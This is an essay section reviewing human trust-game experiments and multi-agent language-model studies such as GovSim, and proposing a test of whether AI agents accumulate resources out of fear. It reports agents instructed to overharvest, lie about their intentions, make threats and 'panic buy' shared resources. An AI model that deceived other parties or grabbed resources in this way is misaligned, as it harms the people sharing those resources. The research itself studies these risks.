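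## What have experiments with people and AI agents found?

Experiments with people match the theory more closely than those with AI agents. To test whether people stop cooperating once their suspicion passes the threshold, experimenters can pay some participants to be greedy and tell everyone how likely they are to be paired with one. Researchers who study AI agents have mostly made agents greedy through written instructions in their prompts, and haven't told the other agents how common greedy agents are.

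### Kydd's trust game in the laboratory

In Yoder and Haynes's experiment at Purdue University, 321 people, almost all undergraduates, played Kydd's two-round trust game. Each of the 18 sessions had 24 to 43 games, and players got a random partner for each game. Each player was either benign (the counterpart of a bounded agent) or hostile. The second round paid as follows:

| Own choice and partner's choice | Benign player | Hostile player |
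|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Defect while the partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Cooperate while the partner defects | $0 | $0 |

Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round paid between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done and could earn another 50 cents by guessing their partner's type.

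Several of Kydd's predictions held. Two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. Both types cooperated less in the first round as the stakes rose, but hostile players stopped sooner, so cooperation became better evidence of good intentions. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Accordingly, a cooperative move raised partners' trust more when the stakes were higher.

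But players cooperated far less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every pair of benign players should have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the cooperation rate never rose much above 40%. When two thirds of players were benign, the rate peaked at 54%. When only one third were benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at moderate stakes. Low initial trust therefore made reassurance much harder than Kydd's conclusion suggests. This is less surprising given that the range of workable stakes is narrow when trust is low.

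Excessive fear seems to explain part of the shortfall. In conditions where cooperating in the first round would have paid better, benign players still defected 43.4% of the time. For example, with high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, cooperating had an expected payoff of $0.91 and defecting only $0.65. The players who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated, and their trust rose less when they saw a partner cooperate. Yoder and Haynes conclude that only some people tend to assume the worst. Offensive realism may therefore describe how part of the population behaves, even though it fails as a theory of rational states.

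A minority of such people can give benign players a good reason to defect. With the payments in the table, a benign player in a single round should cooperate only if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. If two thirds of players are benign and hostile players never cooperate, a benign player should cooperate only if more than three quarters of the benign players do.

Even in the high-trust condition, one partner in three was hostile, so the experiment doesn't cover populations with very few maximizers. The possible losses were also small. A benign player who cooperated with a defector in the second round ended up with 33 cents less than if they had defected, while an AI agent might lose everything its goal depends on. Since the experimenters told players the true probabilities, the results don't show what happens when suspicion is unfounded. Yoder and Haynes add that the model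 might predict policymakers' behaviour more accurately than students', since policymakers may reason better.

### Fear without greed

The benign players had no selfish reason to defect, because exploiting a cooperative partner paid them 33 cents less than cooperating. Yoder and Haynes doubt that the players misunderstood the game, since participants' comments suggested that they largely understood it and their behaviour didn't change much with practice. Some may have disliked risk. The experiment can't distinguish fear of hostile players from fear that other benign players would defect because they were afraid.

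A first-strike game could separate them. Each of two players can pay a small sum to disable the other, who then loses most of their money and can't strike back. If the attacker gains nothing else and both players know it, the main reason to attack is fear that the other will attack first. The share of greedy players and the belief p are then both zero, so frequent attacks would be evidence for the equilibrium of universal accumulation that Kydd left out of his analysis.

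In public goods games, people cooperate more than theory predicts. A purely selfish player contributes nothing, so the simplest theory predicts no contributions. Yoder and Haynes note that the free-rider problem in experiments is far smaller than this, citing a 1995 survey by the economist John Ledyard, among other work. People cooperate less than predicted in games where theory expects nearly everyone to cooperate, but both results make sense if people differ in how selfish and how fearful they are.

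A high average contribution doesn't show how many free riders a group can have before the others stop contributing. Fehr and Schmidt's theory implies that in some small groups, one free rider is enough to end contributions. To test this directly, an experimenter could first observe how much each person contributes and then form groups with different numbers of free riders.

### A greedy newcomer at the lake

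Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play such games too. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five language-model agents share a resource. In one scenario, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles at the end of each month, up to that limit, so each can safely take 10 tons a month. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what each one took and can discuss it. The other two scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

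To test how well cooperation holds up, Piatti and colleagues let four agents manage the resource for three months and then added a greedy newcomer. In the lake scenario, they told the newcomer that it just wanted to make money, didn't care if the fish ran out and was willing to break rules. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, the best performer in their main tests. The next table compares five runs of each scenario with five ordinary runs in which no agent had greedy instructions.

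| Scenario | Ordinary runs that lasted 12 months | Runs with newcomer that lasted 12 months | Average months, ordinary | Average months, with newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| River | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 9.2 | 3.4 |

The newcomer did the most damage where cooperation was already fragile, but the lake survived every time. In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it. The greedy agent adapted to the group, which is the opposite of what the theory of defensive accumulation predicts. But this newcomer was a poor imitation of an unbounded maximizer. A maximizer that cared about the long run would not want to destroy the lake, because it would then have nothing left to catch.

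The collapses also don't show that the other agents became greedy. If four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake and the fifth takes 56, the fish die out in one month even if the other four change nothing. Across the three scenarios, the proportion of catches above the sustainable level rose only from 10.8% to 15.7%. The newcomer made as many as a fifth of all catches, so it alone could account for the increase. The test also changed the other agents' prompts to describe them as locals who cared about their village, which may have made them more cooperative than the agents in the ordinary runs.

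GovSim also provides evidence about signalling, because Piatti and colleagues ran versions in which the agents couldn't talk. Overuse was 21% lower when they could. For GPT-4o, the river lasted 9.2 months with discussion and 2.4 without. But the effect varied by model and scenario, and a lake shared by Qwen-110B agents lasted longer when they couldn't talk. None of these agents had a hidden greedy goal, so the result shows that talking can help agents coordinate, but not that a bounded agent can use talk to prove what it wants.

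### One uncooperative agent in four

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used GovSim with newer models and a more capable troublemaker. One of four agents followed a plan for one of six uncooperative behaviours, such as taking too much while sounding friendly, making threats or lying about its intentions. The software drafted several plans, picked the best based partly on how much the agent would gain and how hard the plan would be to detect, and revised it after every round. The table shows averages over the six behaviours for four of the six models tested. A full run lasted 12 rounds, and overuse is the proportion of actions that took more than the sustainable amount.

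| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

We can use these figures to check roughly whether the other agents changed their behaviour too. If each agent acts once per round, the uncooperative agent takes a quarter of all actions, so it can't push overuse above 25% by itself. With GPT-4.1-mini, the other three must have overused the resource in at least one in eight of their own actions, although agents running on that model never did so when all were cooperative. With Llama-3.1-405B, the other three must have overused it in at least half of their actions.

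This still doesn't show that the others were afraid or copying the troublemaker. The sustainable amount falls as the resource shrinks, so an agent could start to count as overusing it without taking any more than before. To find out, one would have to check whether the cooperative agents took more than before, and why.

One of the six behaviours, which Kulshreshtha and colleagues call panic buying, closely resembles defensive accumulation. The agent takes resources early in case others take them first. In the fishery tests with GPT-4.1-mini, panic buying destroyed the resource more slowly than open greed did. But the researchers had written the panic into the agent's plan, so the result shows how panic buying can affect a group, not whether a peaceful agent would start doing it without such instructions.

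### Does selfishness spread?

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, varied the share of selfish players much more widely. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to devise strategies for three games and write them as code. Some prompts asked for a selfish strategy, with words such as "opportunistic", and others for a collective one, with words such as "altruistic". Groups of 4 to 256 strategies then played for 20 rounds. Each strategy could respond to how many players had cooperated in the previous round, but not to which ones, and the game didn't reveal how many of the others were selfish.

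In the public goods game, each contribution doubles in value and everyone shares the total equally. Groups using strategies from Claude or GPT did well until the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%, when total payoffs collapsed. Selfish strategies therefore had to be a majority before cooperation broke down. Willis and colleagues suggest this happened because the collective strategies kept cooperating as long as a significant minority of others did. In tests with groups of four, the average collective strategy from these two models was close to cooperating if at least one of the three opponents had cooperated in the previous round.

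Gemini's collective strategies were closer to a stricter rule of cooperating only if all three opponents had. A single defector would make a player with that rule stop cooperating. Yet Gemini's groups still did well when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies cooperated much more than the other models' did. The same prompt thus produced greedier strategies in some models than in others, so an agent with selfish instructions isn't necessarily a maximizer.

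Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, selfish or collective, for their AI assistant. After each set of games, every user compared results with another user picked at random and might switch to that user's choices. The chance of switching was 50% if the two had done equally well and rose to 73% at the largest possible difference in payoffs. Besides the public goods game, the assistants played one in which at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster and one in which they harvested a shared resource. The table shows the averages after 2,000 rounds of imitation. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

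| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfishness spreads here because users copy whatever gets better results, so fear isn't necessary. Contagion requires fear, but it can happen even if nobody has seen selfishness succeed.

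The effect of group size is also hard to interpret, because larger groups make selfishness more profitable as well as adding more rivals. In the public goods game, a player gets back half of what it contributes in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues say small groups did better because their members were more likely to all be cooperative, and successful groups attract imitators. They caution that players had only two choices and couldn't communicate. The results also depend on how strongly users favour higher payoffs, although larger groups carried more risk throughout. They present their results as signs of risk, not as forecasts.

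Adding selfish agents doesn't always make a group worse off. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) first compared populations of simple rule-following agents that were all altruistic, all selfish or half of each. The altruists did best in a harsh environment, but the mixed population did best in a rich one, where its variety gave the agents more behaviours to learn from. When language models were instructed to act altruistically or selfishly instead, some altruistic groups harvested too little and starved, a failure that experiments measuring only overuse would not detect. Smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish.

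### How small a minority can change a group?

A group may also follow a minority simply because its members want to match one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Two agents at a time chose a letter from a list. Each gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Groups of 24 settled on a common letter, even though the agents remembered only their last few games and their prompt didn't mention a wider population.

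Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already settled on one of two letters and added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other. They measured how large this minority had to be before nearly everyone switched. The required share ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% for Llama-2-70b-Chat. The 2% figure came from a population of 48, so it corresponds to one agent. In groups running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one convention was so weak that the agents abandoned it without a committed minority. Ashery and colleagues cite experiments with people that support a threshold of about 25%.

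Much of this variation comes from preferences for particular letters, which agents develop only when they interact. Agents running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had no clear preference between the letters Q and M in their first game, but by the third they were more likely to choose M. A group that has settled on the favoured letter is harder to switch to another. A developer who tested one agent alone would have seen no preference and could not have predicted how easily the group would switch.

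The naming game is a weak analogy for a population with a few maximizers. The committed agents follow a fixed rule and aren't greedy, and no agent has resources to lose. Agents do equally well whichever letter they all use, whereas universal accumulation leaves bounded agents worse off than universal restraint. The experiment shows that a very small minority can sometimes change what a whole group of language models does, but not that it can make the group abandon a better option for a worse one.

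### The experiment still to run

Using AI agents, these studies have tested whether one greedy agent can damage a shared resource, whether selfish instructions spread when users copy success, and whether a committed minority can change a convention. None has tested the threshold or contagion. To do that, experimenters would have to give agents resources that a rival can take and vary what the agents believe about their rivals. In GovSim and in the games of Willis and colleagues, an agent can't seize what another has already collected, so there is no private stock to defend.

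In a fairly simple direct test, two agents would each start with everything their goals require, and each could give up 1 point to build up more. An agent would lose 20 points if it held back while the other built up, and would gain nothing if the other held back. The experimenter would tell both agents that there is a 1%, 4%, 6% or 20% chance that the other is a maximizer. If agents expect other bounded agents to hold back, building up is worthwhile only when that chance is above 5%. So if the theory is right, they should hold back at 1% and 4% and build up at 6% and 20%. Neither agent would actually be a maximizer, so any buildup must have some other cause, such as fear.

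To test contagion, the experimenter could give agents different costs and tell them how those costs are distributed. One group could have evenly spread costs, and another could have a gap just above its dominant strategy types, as in the two earlier examples where these types made up 1.25% of the population. If only the first group accumulated, that would suggest agents reason about others slightly more fearful than themselves.

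Language models' training data may include descriptions of the security dilemma and the stag hunt, so an agent that recognized the game might give the textbook answer but behave differently when real resources were at risk. Experimenters could reduce this problem by using an ordinary task with the same payoffs, such as two agents reserving computing time for their users.
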